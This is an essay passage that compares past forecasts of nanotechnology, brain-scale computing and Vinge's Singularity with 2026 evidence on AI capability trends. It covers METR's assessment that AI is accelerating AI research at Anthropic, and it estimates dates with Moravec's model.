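Porter's dates of 2000 and 2005 and Drexler's date of 2015 have all passed. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that the field had "begun to pick up steam", but the supercomputer record contains no jump that an outside technology might have caused.

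The argument that assemblers would make the Moore's law dates too late therefore failed because its third premise, that assemblers would come first, was wrong. Ordinary chips have already passed every brain estimate up to 10¹⁷ ops on Linpack, so assemblers can no longer help computers reach those estimates sooner. They could still help computers reach the Blue Brain figure sooner, since LineShine has only about a ninth of that power. At one doubling every two years, supercomputers would reach it without them in about 2033.

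The premise that molecular computers would far outperform silicon remains untested. Summit performed about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule, while Drexler calculated 2 × 10¹⁶ for his mechanical computer. On paper, his design is about a million times as efficient, although the two figures count different kinds of operations.

### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original graph, the length of task the leading models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

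The models did worse at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar divide in its data, with progress accelerating mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers.

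There is now also direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, the feedback that Yudkowsky and Moravec tried to model. METR spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

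Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

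Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets once it observes that AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, or expects that it will. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher who did not work on the review, quoted the filing and judged that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

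According to Cotra, a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger gain in the researchers' own speed. Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute (the computation used to train a model) and better algorithms. AI help speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total pace, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

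Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, this gives a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

This supports both sides of the 1998 dispute. Hanson had argued that computers made engineers "smarter" without speeding up progress, but the pace at Anthropic does seem to have changed. However, if a tenfold gain in research labour only doubles the pace, difficulty offsets most of the gain, as Hanson said it would, while Yudkowsky assumed in his halving series that it would offset none.

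Finney had suggested comparing the power of all computers with that of all human brains. According to the Chinese report on LineShine, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²². That is about 2% of the total for all human brains using Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, and about 0.002% using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI is already speeding up research, it is doing so without first having matched humanity's total computing power.

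METR's figures can also be used in Moravec's mixed equation, in which people contribute at a steady rate of 1 and computers at a growing rate *V*. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, *V* is 0.8. Computing power then becomes infinite after log₂(1 + 1/*V*), or 1.17, ordinary doubling times. The table applies this formula to METR's range of estimates, using Epoch AI's doubling time of 21 months.

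| Pace compared with before | AI's contribution (*V*) | Doubling times left | Date in Moravec's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.08 | 3.8 | mid-2033 |
| 1.4 times | 0.32 | 2.0 | 2030 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 1.2 | late 2028 |
| 2.9 times | 1.52 | 0.7 | early 2028 |

These dates rely on a model that Moravec considered too optimistic, and METR measured one company's AI models, not the growth of the world's knowledge. But they show how heavily the forecast depends on a quantity that METR could estimate only roughly. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period.

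### What would count as Vinge's Singularity

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. Whether greater-than-human intelligence has already arrived depends on how strictly one interprets the definition.

The route through close partnership between people and computers is the easiest to make a case for. If Anthropic's researchers really get ten times as much done, someone could call the combination of researcher and computer superhuman. But Vinge would probably have wanted more. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not count that as the Singularity. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from a strong form that is different in kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at very high speed might never produce a human insight.

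Vinge called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the event, so a model that beats people at mathematics or programming would not qualify while people still decide what to work on. METR's judgement tasks suggest that the missing ability is judgement. An AI that chose research directions better than the best scientists, and used that ability to build a still better successor, would meet Vinge's description. A group of people and machines that did this together would also meet it, even if no single program were superhuman. A doubling of the pace of progress would not meet it unless it led to further doublings.

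Vinge was right that software would lag behind hardware, since the fastest computer passed Moravec's estimate about two decades ago.

### What explains the timing

On one reading of the record, the growth of computing power was a good guide to AI's progress. Moravec had argued that AI had stagnated because computers were too weak, and that it would revive as they improved. Neural networks, an old idea, began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, after graphics processors had made parallel arithmetic cheap. In Ponce's chart, a dollar bought about 100 times as much computing in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, as in 2008. Bostrom had doubted that backpropagation would work for large networks, but it later did, on much larger computers. A reader in 1998 who added a decade or two for software to Bostrom's hardware dates would have expected capable AI between about 2015 and the early 2040s.

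That range is so wide that it would have been hard to get wrong. The other reading is that the forecasters chose the wrong milestone. They asked when a computer could run a brain, but nothing in particular happened when the fastest computers reached 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training an AI model turned out to need far more computing than running one. The largest training runs now take at least 10²⁶ operations, which would take a computer running at 10¹⁷ operations per second more than 30 years. Companies finish them in months by using many thousands of chips at once.

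The forecasts did not account for growth in spending on chips. Bostrom asked how much computing a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy, and in 1997 he thought that even massive extra funding would add little in the short term. Epoch AI now estimates that the AI computing power installed each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.68, which is more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

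Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explained that spending on AI computing sustains itself because more revenue pays for more computing. Revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. As new hardware went to AI data centres, only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 supercomputer rankings in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history.

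The forecasters also paid little attention to training data. Bostrom expected it to come from cameras and microphones, and Kurzweil relied on brain scans. Language models instead learned from text that people had written, much of it on the internet. According to Our World in Data, the datasets used to train notable AI systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2010 to 2025, or about three million-fold in all, after decades of growing 1.3-fold a year. A 2025 computer limited to the data available in 1998 would have had far less to learn from.

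These explanations are difficult to separate because the causes multiply each other's effects. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes progress as depending on computing power, data and research work, and notes that help from AI directly increases only the research work. Cheap computing also made it practical to test more algorithms, and better algorithms made it worth buying more computing.

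The acceleration of AI progress in 2026 is the clearest case that hardware alone does not account for. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Growth in computing power may have been a good guide to AI progress until about 2025, but it has been a worse one since, because anyone extrapolating from it alone would have missed the acceleration.
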